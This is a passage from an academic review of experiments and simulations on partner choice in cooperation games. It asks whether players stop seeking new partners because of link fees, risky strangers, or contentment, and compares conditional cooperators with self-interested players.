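Graser and colleagues then compare two responses to a partner who defects after the first round. One type of cooperator, here called the retaliator, stays and defects until chance separates the pair. The other, the leaver, goes back to the pool. If half of the population are leavers and the other half always defect, a leaver in the pool is as likely to meet a defector as another leaver. But two leavers stay together for five rounds on average, while a leaver and a defector stay together for only 1.8. So at any moment, 74% of leavers (5/6.8) have another leaver as their partner, compared with 26% of defectors. Assortment, the difference between these shares, is 47 percentage points, even though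 every new match is random.

If the cooperators retaliate instead of leaving, all pairs last equally long and there is no assortment. At any moment, half of the retaliators have a defector as their partner. Retaliators earn 0.72 points a round on average, compared with 1.06 for the leavers.

When defectors are rare, leaving them has the drawback of freeing them to exploit someone else. A single defector earns about 1.33 a round among leavers but only 0.48 among retaliators, since the first retaliator he meets keeps him in a worthless partnership until it ends by chance. He still earns less than the cooperators in both cases. When nearly everyone defects, retaliating is better than leaving, since a leaver would probably just swap one defector for another, but cooperators of both types die out anyway.

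Leaving also protects cooperation against a slower threat, the spread of cooperators who can't punish. When no one needs punishing, these players do as well as other cooperators, so they can become common by chance, and defectors can then exploit them. Graser and colleagues find that when defectors and both types of cooperator are present, those who don't punish tend to decline more if the other cooperators are leavers. Leavers end up mostly with partners who cooperate, while players who don't punish stay with defectors who keep exploiting them.

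Leavers make the pool worse for themselves, because those who have found each other are rarely in it. If a fifth of the population always defects, the same arithmetic gives a pool with about 28% defectors, so a player with a good partner has even less reason to go back.

### Why the number of places matters

Both models show that leaving bad partners can be enough for cooperation to evolve. But in the models, as in the three-partner experiments, players don't decide how many partner slots they have, so the results cannot show that people search only after leaving a partner.

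When players can have as many partners as they like, the replacement rule is incomplete. It explains why a player with six partners replaces one she drops, but not why she wanted six rather than five or ten. She may have stopped at six because another link would cost too much or because six felt like enough, but in either case one of the other two explanations accounts for the number. The replacement rule is enough on its own only if the number is accidental, for example if she keeps however many partners she began with.

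The players in Wang, Suri and Watts's experiment kept adding partners and rarely dropped any, so most of their search cannot have been for replacements. Players who face a limit or a rising cost may still search only to replace bad partners. In Seoul, a cooperator who followed this rule would have sent proposals to strangers after losing a partner and hardly any otherwise, whether she had three cooperative partners or eight.

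## Whether link costs, risky strangers or contentment end the search

A cooperator in Seoul who stopped at six partners may have wanted to avoid the fee for a seventh, thought the remaining strangers too risky, or felt that six were enough. The payoffs show when stopping was in her financial interest, so contentment is needed to explain only the cases when it wasn't.

### When another partner is worth the fee

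Sohn and colleagues worked out the best number of links for a single round, but not when a player should keep looking if more rounds are to come. Their payoffs allow a rough rule, though the arithmetic that follows is not theirs. In the low-cost sessions, a player with $k$ links pays

$$c = 4.4k^2 - 4.4(k-1)^2 = 4.4(2k-1)$$

points a round for one more. Suppose she cooperates with a stranger who has a probability $p$ of cooperating, and $L$ rounds are left, counting the present one. If he cooperates, she keeps him and earns $75-c$ from the link in each of those rounds. If he defects, she earns nothing from the game, pays $c$ once and drops him. Trying him pays if

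$$pL(75-c) > (1-p)c.$$

With six links, $c$ is 48.4, so a seventh partner who cooperates adds 26.6 points a round, and one who doesn't loses you 48.4 points once. Trying a stranger is worthwhile with at least two rounds left if 60% of strangers cooperate, and with at least eight left if only 20% do. The table gives the minimum number of rounds for other cases.

| Links she has | Fee for one more | 60% of strangers cooperate | 30% | 20% | 5% |
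|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 30.8 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 14 |
| 6 | 48.4 | 2 | 5 | 8 | over 20 |
| 7 | 57.2 | 3 | 8 | 13 | over 20 |
| 8 | 66.0 | 5 | 18 | over 20 | over 20 |

A player who looks only one round ahead would add a seventh partner only if that partner had at least a 65% chance of cooperating. If she considers all ten remaining rounds, a 15% chance is enough, because she gains every round from a partner who keeps cooperating and loses only once to one who defects. So a cooperator with six partners halfway through the game should have kept looking unless nearly all the strangers were defectors.

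In round 10, players in the two low-cost sessions cooperated in 59% and 66% of their choices. If strangers cooperated 60% of the time and ten useful rounds remained, a cooperator who stopped at six partners gave up about 140 points by not trying a seventh. If strangers cooperated only 20% of the time, she gave up about 14. Stopping at six therefore fits a shortage of cooperative strangers, or caution about strangers, better than it fits an attempt to earn as much as possible.

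The sums were also small. Each point was worth 4 won, so 140 points came to about 46 US cents, or 3% of what the average participant took home. Some players may not have thought the money worth the trouble, which is hard to tell apart from contentment.

Most players probably never faced this decision for long. A player with four cooperative partners in every round of a low-cost session would have earned 5,200 points, and at least three quarters of the players in each session earned less. The early rounds lowered these totals, since nobody started with four cooperative partners, but evidently only the more successful players reached six.

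The rule leaves out three factors, but they are too small to change the conclusion. Cooperative pairs in Seoul had about a 4% chance of breaking up each round, which raises the eight rounds in the example to nine. Cooperation collapsed in the last round, so that round hardly counts. On the other hand, if one of the other six partners leaves, the seventh takes that place at the lower fee of 39.6 points.

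Sohn and colleagues also expected players to stop searching early where cooperators are scarce. They argue that finding cooperators would then cost so much that a player would settle for a few links, even if these paid less than they could. That is a kind of contentment, but it comes from poor prospects, whereas their claim that cooperators in Seoul stopped once they had enough cooperative links suggests that those players were doing well.

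The fee and the risk are hard to separate in this game. A cooperator earned zero from a defecting partner, so she could lose only the fee. Without a fee, she could have tried strangers at no cost, however many defected. If every stranger had cooperated, she should have kept adding links until she had ten. When Sohn and colleagues doubled the fee in two of their sessions, they made links more expensive and strangers riskier at the same time. Bednarik's fees applied only to replacement partners. *Cooperation and punishment mechanisms in uncertain and dynamic networks* (2022), whose players formed links for free, lists a fee for forming, keeping or cutting links among the things left to test.

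### Why the remaining strangers get worse

The chance that a stranger cooperates changes during a game even if nobody's behavior does. Suppose 100 cooperators and 100 defectors each want one partner. In every round, those without a steady partner pair up at random. Two cooperators who meet stay together and stop looking, and all other pairs split up.

In the first round, half of the strangers are cooperators. About 50 cooperators find each other and leave, so 50 cooperators and 100 defectors remain for the second round, and a third of strangers cooperate. The share falls to a quarter in the third round, a fifth in the fourth and a tenth by the ninth. The remaining cooperators are just as cooperative as those who left, but they have been unlucky.

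Players in Seoul could have many partners, so a cooperator who found one did not have to leave the pool. But a link formed only if both players proposed it, so her prospects depended on who would propose to her, and defectors sent more proposals than cooperators. Suppose half of the strangers are cooperators who each propose to three people, and the other half are defectors who each propose to 12. If they choose at random, only one in five of the strangers who propose to her is a cooperator. With six partners, she would then need eight rounds to make a new link worthwhile, compared with two if cooperators and defectors sent equally many proposals.

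Falling search and a worsening pool can also reinforce each other. Suppose five rounds are left and 60% of strangers cooperate. According to the table, a player with eight links should still try a new partner. If the share falls to 30%, players with seven or eight links should stop searching, while those with six should continue. But players with seven links are mostly cooperators, so their departure lowers the share of cooperators in the pool further. Once it is down to 20%, players with six links should stop too.

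The fall in search in Seoul could have started with the fee, which discourages the best-connected players first. It could equally have started with a few cooperators who were happy with their partners and stopped proposing, after which others stopped for purely financial reasons. Contentment would then have caused much of the fall, even though most players who stopped were not content.

Late in Scholz and Ahn's experiment, which had the same fees, members of the two lowest-earning groups cooperated with new partners less than 5% of the time. If the strangers available to the successful cooperators were like that, even someone with only two partners would have needed five more rounds for a new link to become profitable. In round 16 only five rounds were left, including the last, in which hardly anyone cooperated. Almost nobody should search among such strangers, however few partners they have,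 so a fall in search that late is weak evidence about whether players had enough partners.

### Simulated players who turn on strangers

Cooperators can close themselves off even without a link fee. Hruschka and Henrich (2006), in *Friendship, cliquishness, and the emergence of cooperation*, simulated populations of 100 to 2,000 individuals who each played one prisoner's dilemma per round, with no link fee. Each individual could remember up to three partners and kept a score for each based on the payoffs from their games together. In every round, individuals first tried to pair up with a remembered partner who also remembered them. Those who failed met at random.

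Some individuals always defected. The others cooperated with remembered partners, apart from occasional mistakes, and with strangers if they had room in memory for another partner. When their memory was full, they defected on strangers with a probability that Hruschka and Henrich call cliquishness. Offspring inherited their parent's cliquishness with small random changes, so it could evolve. Because two strangers could become partners only if both had cooperated, a fully cliquish individual with three partners never added or replaced a partner.

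If cliquishness had made no difference to success, its average would have stayed around 0.5. In populations where cooperators did well, the average was always above 0.6 and mostly between 0.8 and 0.9. Eight cliquish cooperators among 392 defectors consistently took over the whole population.

A cooperator with enough partners benefits from being cliquish because refusing to cooperate with strangers both prevents exploitation and lets the cooperator exploit strangers who do cooperate. Defectors keep meeting each other, or cliquish individuals who also defect against them. The pool of strangers worsens here too, but now it includes cooperators who exploit strangers.

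Hruschka and Henrich compared these cliquers with cooperators who were always friendly to strangers and left any partner who defected, which is close to Quit-for-Tat. When individuals made mistakes 5% of the time, defectors wiped out the friendly cooperators. The cliquers also forgave occasional defections and gave weight to a partner's longer record, so the comparison doesn't show that friendliness to strangers caused the friendly cooperators to die out. When mistakes are frequent, a player who leaves after a single defection soon loses good partners.

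Cliquishness fell as the benefit of cooperation rose relative to its cost. This is what one would expect from the stopping rule, since the gains from a good partner then make up for the losses from a bad one more quickly. Hruschka and Henrich's cooperators therefore seem to close themselves off mainly because strangers are risky.

Hruschka and Henrich set the size of the memory in the simulation, and that size determines how many partners are enough. A fourth partner was worth little there because everyone played one game per round, whereas in Seoul a seventh partner meant a seventh game. Another partner in the simulation was useful only when none of the first three was available. In most runs, a meeting with a remembered partner failed by accident 5% of the time, so the chance that accidents alone would rule out all three was one in 8,000.

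Even so, the simulation suggests how contentment and risk could be related. If people's ancestors did well by ignoring strangers once they had a few reliable friends, people today might feel that six partners are enough, even in a laboratory where a seventh would earn them more. Contentment would then end the search, but it would have evolved because strangers were risky. This is speculation, because a simulation can show that such a disposition could spread but not that people have it.

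Cliquing would also be hard to spot in the Seoul data. A cliquer with six good partners and one new one would cooperate with the six and defect on the newcomer. Sohn and colleagues left players who mixed cooperation and defection in this way out of their analysis of strategies, and nobody has reported whether the partners these players defected on were mostly newcomers.

### What players know about strangers

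If fear of defectors ends the search, cooperators should add partners more readily when they can check strangers first. Antonioni and colleagues tested something close to this with six groups of 20 students in Lausanne. Links were free, and a cooperator gained 10 points a round from each neighbour who cooperated and lost 10 to each who defected. Before accepting a candidate, a player could see that person's latest choice for 0, 4 or 8 points, depending on the group.

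| Price of information | Cooperation in the last five periods | Average neighbours at the end | Candidates that cooperators checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | about 6 | 95% |
| 4 | 57% | about 5 | under 80% |
| 8 | 38% | under 4 | about 60% |

Links were free throughout, so their price cannot explain why networks were sparser when information was expensive. A desire for a fixed number of partners cannot explain it either. When information was free, cooperators linked to other cooperators whenever they could, almost always refused defectors, and gave no sign of having enough partners. However, each player could ask for only one new partner per period, and six neighbours out of a possible 19 may be too few to satisfy anyone.

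Expensive information also made defectors harder to detect, so defecting paid better, and by the final period only about 35% of players in the most expensive condition cooperated. Cooperators there had fewer neighbours partly because there were fewer cooperators to find. The averages also include defectors, who were the majority in that condition and neither gained nor lost by linking to each other. With two groups per price, the experiment cannot show whether cooperators with few neighbours were cautious or unlucky.

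The students who cooperated checked about 60% of candidates, at 8 points each. If 35% of strangers cooperated, accepting a stranger without checking and cutting the link after one bad round would have lost them only 6.5 points on average. Some may have reckoned that a bad link would last longer than a round, or that cutting it would take up the move they could have used to ask for someone new. But the choice also fits people who dislike being exploited and will pay a little extra to avoid it. Such people would stop searching in a bad pool sooner than they would by following the stopping rule.

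Cuesta, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2015), in *Reputation drives cooperative behaviour and network formation in human groups*, varied how much of a player's history others could see. When more of the history was visible, cooperators formed more links with each other and those links lasted longer. Players judged each other by a weighted average of their past cooperation rate and their most recent action, so a good record softened the effect of a single defection. A later comment, *Reputation is required for cooperation to emerge in dynamic networks* (2018), cites a condition, apparently from this experiment, in which players knew nothing about each other and cooperation declined rapidly.

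These results support the view that the risk of strangers deters cooperators from seeking new partners, since a visible record reduces that risk. They don't show whether cooperators who already had many partners accepted strangers with excellent records. Such players should have accepted if only risk ends the search, but some would have refused if they had enough partners.

More information can also make partnerships less stable, at least in theory. Padget, Fawcett and colleagues, in *Choosing friends in an uncertain world*, model individuals who have one partner at a time and decide after each round whether to try someone else. Each individual learns by Bayesian updating, which means starting with an expectation and revising it with every new observation. Someone who begins with no idea how cooperative a partner is, and then sees that partner cooperate in $C$ of $I$ rounds, expects a cooperation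 rate of

$$\frac{C+1}{I+2}.$$

A partner who has cooperated in eight of ten rounds therefore has an expected cooperation rate of 75%. If the individual knows nothing about anyone else, a stranger's rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The stranger then has a 25% chance of being better, and in the model the individual leaves with that same probability.

Padget and colleagues then let individuals use their experience with past partners to judge strangers. In simulations with ten individuals, those who gave this experience any weight changed partners more often than those who gave it none, and increasing the weight made little further difference. Information makes an individual surer which partners are worth keeping and which are worth leaving. But a partnership lasts only if both partners want to stay. If each wants to stay with a probability of 80%, the pair has only a 64%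 chance of lasting another round.

According to this model, people may stay with their partners because they know too little about the alternatives to prefer them, which an observer could easily mistake for satisfaction. The model is a poor guide to how many partners people want, because it allows each person only one at a time. Its main results also come from a snowdrift game, in which a player facing a defector does better by cooperating than by defecting too. A bad partner does less damage there than in a prisoner's dilemma.

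This seems to contradict the longer-lasting links that Cuesta and colleagues found, but the two concern different situations. Padget and colleagues counted all partnerships, good and bad, and their individuals had to give up a partner to try another. Cuesta and colleagues' finding is about links between cooperators, in a network where players could have several partners. Players' records should lead others to cut links with defectors and should reassure cooperators about each other. Padget and colleagues also acknowledge evidence against their prediction. Female baboons have more stable partnerships in small, stable groups, where they probably know each other better. Padget and colleagues suggest that baboons may lose too much by going without a partner to risk a change.

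### Commitment to old partners

Sociologists have studied the same question in experiments on trade, where commitment means continuing to deal with the same partner although others are available. Kollock's *The Emergence of Exchange Structures* (1994) examined how uncertainty affects who trades with whom. If buyers can easily judge the quality of a good, as with rice, they have little reason to stay with one seller, so they remain open to others. If they can't, as with raw rubber, buyers who find an honest seller tend to stay with that seller.

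*Uncertainty, trust, and commitment formation in the United States and Japan* (Yamagishi, Cook and Watabe, 1998) reports the same effect of uncertainty in two experiments run in those countries. People who generally distrust others also formed committed relations more often than people who generally trust them. This too points to risk, because it is not obvious why people's opinion of strangers should matter if they stayed with a partner only because they were satisfied.

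An earlier Japanese experiment makes that reading less certain. In *Trust and commitment under social uncertainty*, Yamagishi, Watabe and colleagues (1996) again found more commitment when uncertainty was high and among low trusters, but they did not find the interaction they had predicted between the two. If low trusters stay with a partner because they fear strangers, their distrust should matter most when strangers are hardest to judge. Perhaps some of them prefer familiar partners.

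*Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan* (Yamagishi and Yamagishi, 1994), which sets out the theory behind these experiments, describes commitment as a standard solution to uncertainty that becomes a liability when better opportunities exist elsewhere. People in committed relations then have to overcome a "psychological inertia", and trust in strangers helps them do so. Someone held back by this inertia would go on ignoring strangers after they had stopped being risky, which the stopping rule does not allow for.

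Risk can also produce attachment. In the experiment reported in *Risk and trust in social exchange*, some people negotiated their exchanges and others gave without any agreement that they would get something back. Those who gave without an agreement came to trust their partners more and felt more committed to them. Cooperators in Seoul were in a similar position, since only goodwill and the prospect of further rounds stopped a partner from defecting. After ten rounds with the same six people, a player might value them for more than the 75 points each brought her. On this view, an experiment that makes strangers riskier will strengthen both the motive to avoid them and the attachment to current partners. According to *How Do Reputation Systems Affect Commitment and Social Cohesion in Economic Exchange*, rating systems weaken a central motive for forming stable relationships because they reduce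 uncertainty.

None of these experiments isolates contentment as a reason to stop searching. They vary how much players know about strangers or can rely on them, and all the explanations predict that people facing risky strangers will stay with old partners. To isolate contentment, researchers would have to vary how many good partners a player has without changing the link cost or how promising the next partner is.

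The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Back (2010), which *Trust and Partner Selection in Social Networks* (Boero, Bravo and Squazzoni, 2010) describes in its review of the field. The review contrasts two explanations of why people stick with partners. One is that a known partner reduces uncertainty, and the other is a "commitment bias", an attachment that goes beyond any practical advantage. Back's participants, at six locations in the Netherlands, China and the United States, played artists who sold paintings to computer-simulated collectors. Artists were more likely to later choose collectors who had shown commitment early on, even after Back controlled for material benefit and reduced uncertainty.

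This is evidence that loyalty can influence the choice of partner when money and risk do not. The evidence is statistical, so it depends on how well Back measured the other two motives. The artists were also choosing which collectors to deal with, and an artist loyal to an early buyer may still be glad to find another.

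## Whether the players who stop searching are conditional cooperators or careful earners

A player who cares only about money has no reason to turn down a profitable seventh partner, however reliable the first six are. Contentment can therefore end a search only if the player cares about something besides money. So it matters whether the cooperators who stopped searching in Seoul were conditional cooperators, who prefer to return cooperation, or careful earners, who care only about their own money and cooperate because they expect partners to drop them if they defect.

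Most partner-choice studies do not separate conditional cooperators from careful earners. They count anyone who cooperates as a cooperator. But Sohn and colleagues write that in their game, if most players cooperate and drop defectors, even a careful earner does best to cooperate until the game is nearly over.

The payoffs suggest how near the end that is. Suppose a careful earner in a low-cost session has six cooperative partners in round 19 of 20, and a lone defector earns 100 points, as in Scholz and Ahn's sister experiment. Defecting on all six would earn her 150 points more in that round than cooperating. But if they then dropped her, she would lose the chance to defect on them in round 20, when she would earn 100 points from each partner who cooperated and 25 from each who defected, minus 110 for the links. If she expects at least a quarter of them to cooperate in round 20, she earns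 more by waiting until then to defect.

### The last round in Seoul

A careful earner has nothing left to gain from cooperating in the last round. Cooperation in Seoul fell from 56–70% of choices in round 19 to an average of 21% in round 20. In round 19, 61 players cooperated with all their partners. In round 20, only 14 did, and 108 of the 146 players who had a partner defected on all their partners.

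The 61 players still wanted to keep their good partners, and proposed again to 96% of those who had just cooperated with them in the low-cost sessions and 99% in the high-cost ones. But they then cooperated with these partners only 43% and 38% of the time, down from 78% and 86% one round earlier and close to 100% for most of the game.

About three in five of these last choices were therefore defections against a partner who had just cooperated. A careful earner would do that, but so might a conditional cooperator. The two players chose at the same time, knowing that the game was ending, so each had to guess what the other would do. A conditional cooperator who expected the partner to defect would defect too, and that expectation was right more often than not.

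The other two in five are more informative because their cooperation could not earn them anything. Some may have been inattentive, but probably not all. These players never cooperated in round 20 with a partner they had kept after a defection in round 19, so their cooperation was conditional, although there cannot have been many such cases. The rate also falls within the 27% to 48% range that Baader and colleagues found for conditional cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas without partner choice.

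These rates count choices rather than people, so a player with eight partners counts eight times as much as a player with one. At most 14 of the 61 players, or 23%, cooperated with everybody again. The share of cooperators who preferred to return cooperation could be lower than 40% if a few well-connected players account for much of the figure, or higher if fear of being cheated made many of them defect. We also cannot tell from the last round who had stopped searching in round 12. That would require comparing the earlier proposals of players who cooperated at the end with those of players who did not, which Sohn and colleagues did not do.

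### Measuring type before players choose partners

A better way to tell conditional cooperators from careful earners is to find out what people prefer before they have any partners to keep. Serdarevic, Strømland and Tjøtta did this in *It pays to be nice*, which reports three experiments with 839 students in Bergen. The students first played a single two-person game with 10 units each, in which every unit contributed paid 0.7 units to each player. They also filled in a contribution table like the one in the Zurich experiments, here with 11 rows.

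The researchers fitted a straight line to each student's answers. They classified students as free riders if the line stayed below 2.5 units throughout, as reciprocators if it stayed within 2.5 units of exact matching, and as unconditional cooperators if it stayed above 7.5. They counted both reciprocators and unconditional cooperators as cooperators. Depending on the experiment and treatment, 53% to 67% of students were cooperators, most of them reciprocators, and 5% to 12% were free riders. The rest belonged to none of these types.

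The students then played the same game for 20 periods in fixed groups of five or nine, with one partner per period. In some groups the computer picked the partners at random. In the others, each student typed in the number of the person they wanted to play with, and two students who had typed each other's numbers played together. The computer left out one of the remaining students, who earned nothing that period, and paired up the others. Students knew only how their own past partners had treated them. On screen, they saw either all their past partners and earnings or only the most recent partner and earnings.

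In the table, the earnings index is 0 if nobody contributes and 100 if everybody contributes everything. The last two columns refer to the groups that could choose partners.

| Group and on-screen record | Type | Earnings, random partners | Earnings, chosen partners | Kept the same partner | Left without a partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five, full record | Cooperators | 50 | 71 | 60% | 18% |
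| Five, full record | Free riders | 95 | 23 | 46% | 27% |
| Nine, full record | Cooperators | 55 | 67 | 56% | 11% |
| Nine, full record | Free riders | 76 | 54 | 48% | 17% |
| Nine, latest period only | Cooperators | 46 | 76 | 65% | 10% |
| Nine, latest period only | Free riders | 89 | 74 | 39% | 13% |

Cooperators earned significantly more in all three experiments when they could choose their partners. Free riders earned less, but the drop was significant only in the groups of five. Serdarevic and colleagues conclude that cooperators out-earn free riders when people choose their partners. The evidence for that is weaker, because the groups with partner choice included only 25 free riders in total, and the two types earned almost the same in the last experiment.

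Choosing partners also did more than help cooperators avoid free riders, since students in the groups of nine without free riders still earned significantly more when they could choose. Perhaps they contributed more because they expected a good partner to come back.

The share of students who got the partner they had asked for rose from 5% in the first period to 72% in the last, and cooperators got theirs more often than free riders did. In groups of five, partner choice made students 22 percentage points more likely to play with someone of their own type, but in groups of nine the increase was 11 points in one experiment and 1 in the other, and neither was significant at the 5% level. Students of different types can evidently form lasting partnerships.

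One reason may be that some free riders learned to act like cooperators. Partner choice did not raise their contributions in the first period, which Serdarevic and colleagues treat as a sign that they were not mimicking. Over the whole game, though, free riders in the groups of nine contributed an average of 4.7 and 5.0 units with partner choice, compared with 2.5 and 1.3 with random partners. The researchers caution that the more cooperative free riders may simply have found partners more often. That can't be the whole explanation, since free riders had a partner in more than 80% of periods, and their averages were still 3.9 and 4.3 if the periods they missed count as contributions of zero. With so few free riders the numbers are uncertain, but these players look like careful earners who took a few periods to see that cooperation was profitable.

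### Free riders in cooperative groups

If careful earners learn to imitate cooperators, they should end up in the best groups. In *Voluntary Association in Public Goods Experiments* (Page, Putterman and Unel, 2005), 16 participants at a time sorted themselves into four groups of four. Every three periods, participants saw each other's average contributions and could pay a small fee to rank the others as future groupmates. The computer put the four people who ranked each other highest into one group, then formed the next group from the rest. High contributors ended up together, and their contributions did not decline over time, as they usually do in mixed groups.

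Page and colleagues compared the middle of the game with the last period and concluded that most participants were conditional cooperators and a minority cared only about money. Kamei and Putterman's *Play it Again* gives the last-period figures. In the groups that formed first, 50% of participants contributed everything they had and just over 10% contributed part of it. In the groups that formed second, 43% contributed everything and 34% contributed part. In the groups that formed third, only 20% contributed nothing, compared with almost 88% in the last period of a version without partner choice.

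A participant who cares only about money should contribute nothing in the last period, so Kamei and Putterman treat the share who still contribute as a minimum for the share of conditional cooperators. This minimum can be far below the true share. In the version without partner choice it would be about 12%, although nothing suggests that those participants had different preferences from the ones who could choose partners. They had probably seen too little cooperation to expect any at the end.

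The figures also suggest that participants in the best groups were not necessarily conditional cooperators. Nearly 40% of participants in the groups that formed first gave nothing in the last period, about twice the share in the groups that formed third. We would expect this if careful earners had worked hardest to get into the best groups. Each session produced only one group of four at each rank, so the difference could also be due to chance. But if it is real, the dense core in Seoul may have contained many careful earners too, since they had good reason to get into it and stay there.

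### Learning that a good record pays

Kamei and Putterman wanted to know whether people learn to invest in a reputation. They had 250 students at Brown University play four games of ten periods in sets of ten people, with new identity numbers in each game so that everyone started with a clean record. In each period, students ranked five possible partners, and the computer paired those who ranked each other best. Depending on the treatment, students saw the candidates' average contribution over all earlier periods of that game, the average over a random half of those periods, or no information about past contributions.

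Every point that either partner contributed paid both of them 0.85 points in some treatments and 0.65 in others. At the higher return, giving a point costs the giver 0.15 points, and each extra point from a future partner brings back 0.85. Giving is therefore profitable if a point given now attracts at least

$$\frac{1-0.85}{0.85} \approx 0.18$$

extra points from future partners. At the lower return, it has to attract 0.54.

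Kamei and Putterman estimated that, with the higher return and full records, a point given in the first period brought in about 1.9 extra points from partners by period 8, and a point given in the seventh period still brought in 0.24. A student who cared only about money should therefore have contributed in at least the first seven of the ten periods, but only in the first three with the lower return. Contributions fit these incentives, staying between 70% and 90% of the maximum for most of each game in the high-return treatments with records and falling quickly in the low-return treatments.

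Students seem to have learned from this. In the treatments with records, contributions in the first period tended to rise from one game to the next. The decline at the end also started sooner in later games, as students tried to stop contributing before their partners did. This may explain why the free riders in Bergen did not contribute more in the first period. They played only one game, so they had not seen how much a good start could earn them.

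Fewer students contributed in the last period of later games. With the higher return and full records, about 58% of students contributed something in the last period of the first game. By the fourth game, the shares in the six treatments had fallen to 10–20%. Kamei and Putterman attribute most of the decline to pessimism about what partners would do, because the students had tables of all possible earnings and had answered control questions. Some may also have needed a game or two to realise that nobody could reward them after the last period. People's preferences are unlikely to have changed that much within two hours, so the share who contribute in the last period depends heavily on what players expect and understand. The Seoul players played their game only once, and their 40% might have been lower if they had played again.

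### When partners can easily leave

Arai, Tooby and Cosmides (2022) suggest in *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* that the motives of conditional cooperators and careful earners may be connected, although asking which of the two someone is assumes that they are separate. They argue that people evolved to be more willing to return cooperation where partners can easily go elsewhere. If so, someone could sincerely want to reciprocate, without working out what it will earn today, because that motive helped people keep good partners in the past.

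They tested this online with 519 people in the United States and 520 in Japan. Participants played a trust game, in which one player sends some of 100 points to another, who receives triple that amount and decides what share to return. The sender can then pay to take points away from the receiver. Participants played each role once. A questionnaire measured how easily they thought the people around them could find new friends and partners. Half of the participants knew that they and their partner could part after two rounds, and the other half expected to keep the same partner.

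Participants who thought that others could easily find new partners returned more. Telling them that their partner in the game could leave had no overall effect, although among Americans the link between this belief and the amount they returned appeared only when leaving was possible. It seems that people's general experience of how easily partners leave mattered more than the rules of the experiment. But the points were worth only imaginary money, and the partners were computer programs, though participants did not know this. Careful earners had no real earnings to protect, so the study is weak evidence of how people behave when cooperation costs them money.

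Arai and colleagues also asked the 505 participants in the first half whether they wanted to stay with their partner or switch to an unknown one, and 38% wanted to switch. The odds of wanting to switch were about 4.5 times as high if the partner had returned 20% of the points instead of 50%, and three times as high if the partner had punished the participant. How much participants themselves had returned made no detectable difference. Among unpunished participants, 34% of those who returned at least half wanted to switch, compared with 31% of those who returned less.

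This is the closest any of these studies comes to comparing how reciprocators and others look for partners, and it suggests that they do so alike, though it doesn't rule out a sizeable difference. The estimated odds ratio for switching is 1.00 for each additional percentage point returned, with a confidence interval from 0.99 to 1.01. Over a difference of 50 points, that interval is consistent with odds of switching from about 40% lower to 65% higher. The amount returned is also an imperfect measure of type, because participants knew that their partner could leave. And since switching meant giving up the current partner, the question measured dissatisfaction with that partner at least as much as interest in a new one.

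No study has connected a person's type, measured beforehand, to how much that person searches. Serdarevic and colleagues measured type in advance and had students name the partner they wanted in every period, so the requests directly record whom each type looked for. But they report results on earnings, matches and how long partnerships lasted, and a partnership lasts only if both people want it to. Students could also have only one partner at a time, so even a full analysis of the requests could not show whether reciprocators stop searching once they have several good partners. Page and colleagues, like Kamei and Putterman, could infer type only from the last period, and participants in both studies ranked old and new partners on the same list.

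The core in Seoul was therefore probably a mixture of conditional cooperators and careful earners, in unknown proportions. If most of those who stopped searching were careful earners, they must have stopped because of the fee and the risk of playing with strangers. If most were conditional cooperators, they may have stopped because they were content, or because a stronger dislike of being cheated made strangers seem riskier than the points alone suggest.

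## Whether closed circles of cooperators help or harm cooperation

The core in Seoul kept defectors away from its members, whatever the members' reasons for not seeking new partners. It also kept out players who defected early and later began to cooperate. A closed circle clearly protects its members, so its overall effect on cooperation depends mostly on how it affects the people outside.

### When cooperators link to anyone

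Akçay (2018), in *Collapse and rescue of cooperation in evolving dynamic networks*, simulated what happens when cooperators do not close their circle. The model has 100 individuals, each a cooperator or a defector for life. At each step, a random individual dies and a newborn replaces it. Individuals with higher payoffs are more likely to be the newborn's parent. The newborn links to its parent, to each of the parent's partners with one probability, and to each remaining individual with another. Akçay calls this last kind of link random. Apart from occasional mutations, newborns inherit their parent's type and both linking probabilities.

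When Akçay kept the linking habits fixed, cooperation survived only if random linking was rare, because cooperators then mostly had other cooperators as partners. When the habits could evolve, cooperation spread quickly and then collapsed. Once nearly everyone cooperated, a link to anyone was likely to be beneficial, so individuals who linked more had more offspring. Random linking became more common, which weakened the tendency of cooperators to partner with each other, and defectors took over.

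Part of the reason is that each cooperator has a fixed amount of help to give, worth $B$ in total, and splits it equally among its partners. Suppose $B$ is 2 and everyone cooperates and has ten links. Each individual then receives ten shares of 0.2, for a total of 2. Someone with 12 links would receive about 2.4, but if everyone had 12 links, each share would shrink and everyone would receive 2 again. Extra links get an individual more help without increasing the total.

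Deducting from individuals' payoffs for each link can stop this process by making random links unprofitable, but the deductions may use up the gains from cooperation. In these simulations, cooperating lowers an individual's payoff by 0.5, so full cooperation yields at most 1.5 each. With a deduction of 0.4 per link, an individual with four links loses 1.6. Akçay found that the average individual could be worse off with this deduction than without it, even though more individuals cooperated. Making cooperation more valuable could also backfire, because it made random links more attractive.

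Players in the laboratory can drop a partner, and they can often refuse one with a bad record. Individuals in Akçay's model can do neither, and they never lose a link by defecting. In some games in the experiment by Wang, Suri and Watts, players filled the network within a few rounds, yet cooperation stayed above 80% for most of the game. Linking to nearly everybody evidently does not destroy cooperation in the short run if players expect to lose partners by defecting.

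Akçay suspects that partner choice would eventually fail too, because there is little to gain from being choosy when almost everyone cooperates, so choosiness would die out. That would happen over generations, so the prediction doesn't apply directly to laboratory games, which last about an hour. The finding about link costs doesn't carry over directly either. Link costs did not save cooperation in a version of the model where cooperators help each partner separately, as they do in Seoul and most laboratory games. Every link in that version had the same cost and benefit, so if one link to a cooperator was worthwhile, they all were. In Seoul the fee rose with each link, so adding partners eventually stopped being worthwhile.

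### Extra chances to leave or to link

Shirado and Christakis tested the effect of keeping cooperators and defectors apart in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*. Groups of 16 people played 30 rounds without knowing when the game would end. A cooperator paid 5 cents per neighbour to give each neighbour 10 cents. In some groups, computer-controlled players, or bots, gave people extra chances to change links besides the usual random draws. Each person had one bot as a neighbour, which always cooperated. There were eight groups per condition.

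| Extra chances from the bots | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 30 |
|---|---|---|
| None (no bots) | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| To make or break a link with a random player | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| To link to someone who had just cooperated | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| To leave a neighbour who had just defected | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Cooperation rose by 19 percentage points, or about three more cooperators in a group of 16, when participants had extra chances to leave defectors. It held steady when the chances were random, so part of the benefit came from more frequent changes and the rest from directing them at defectors.

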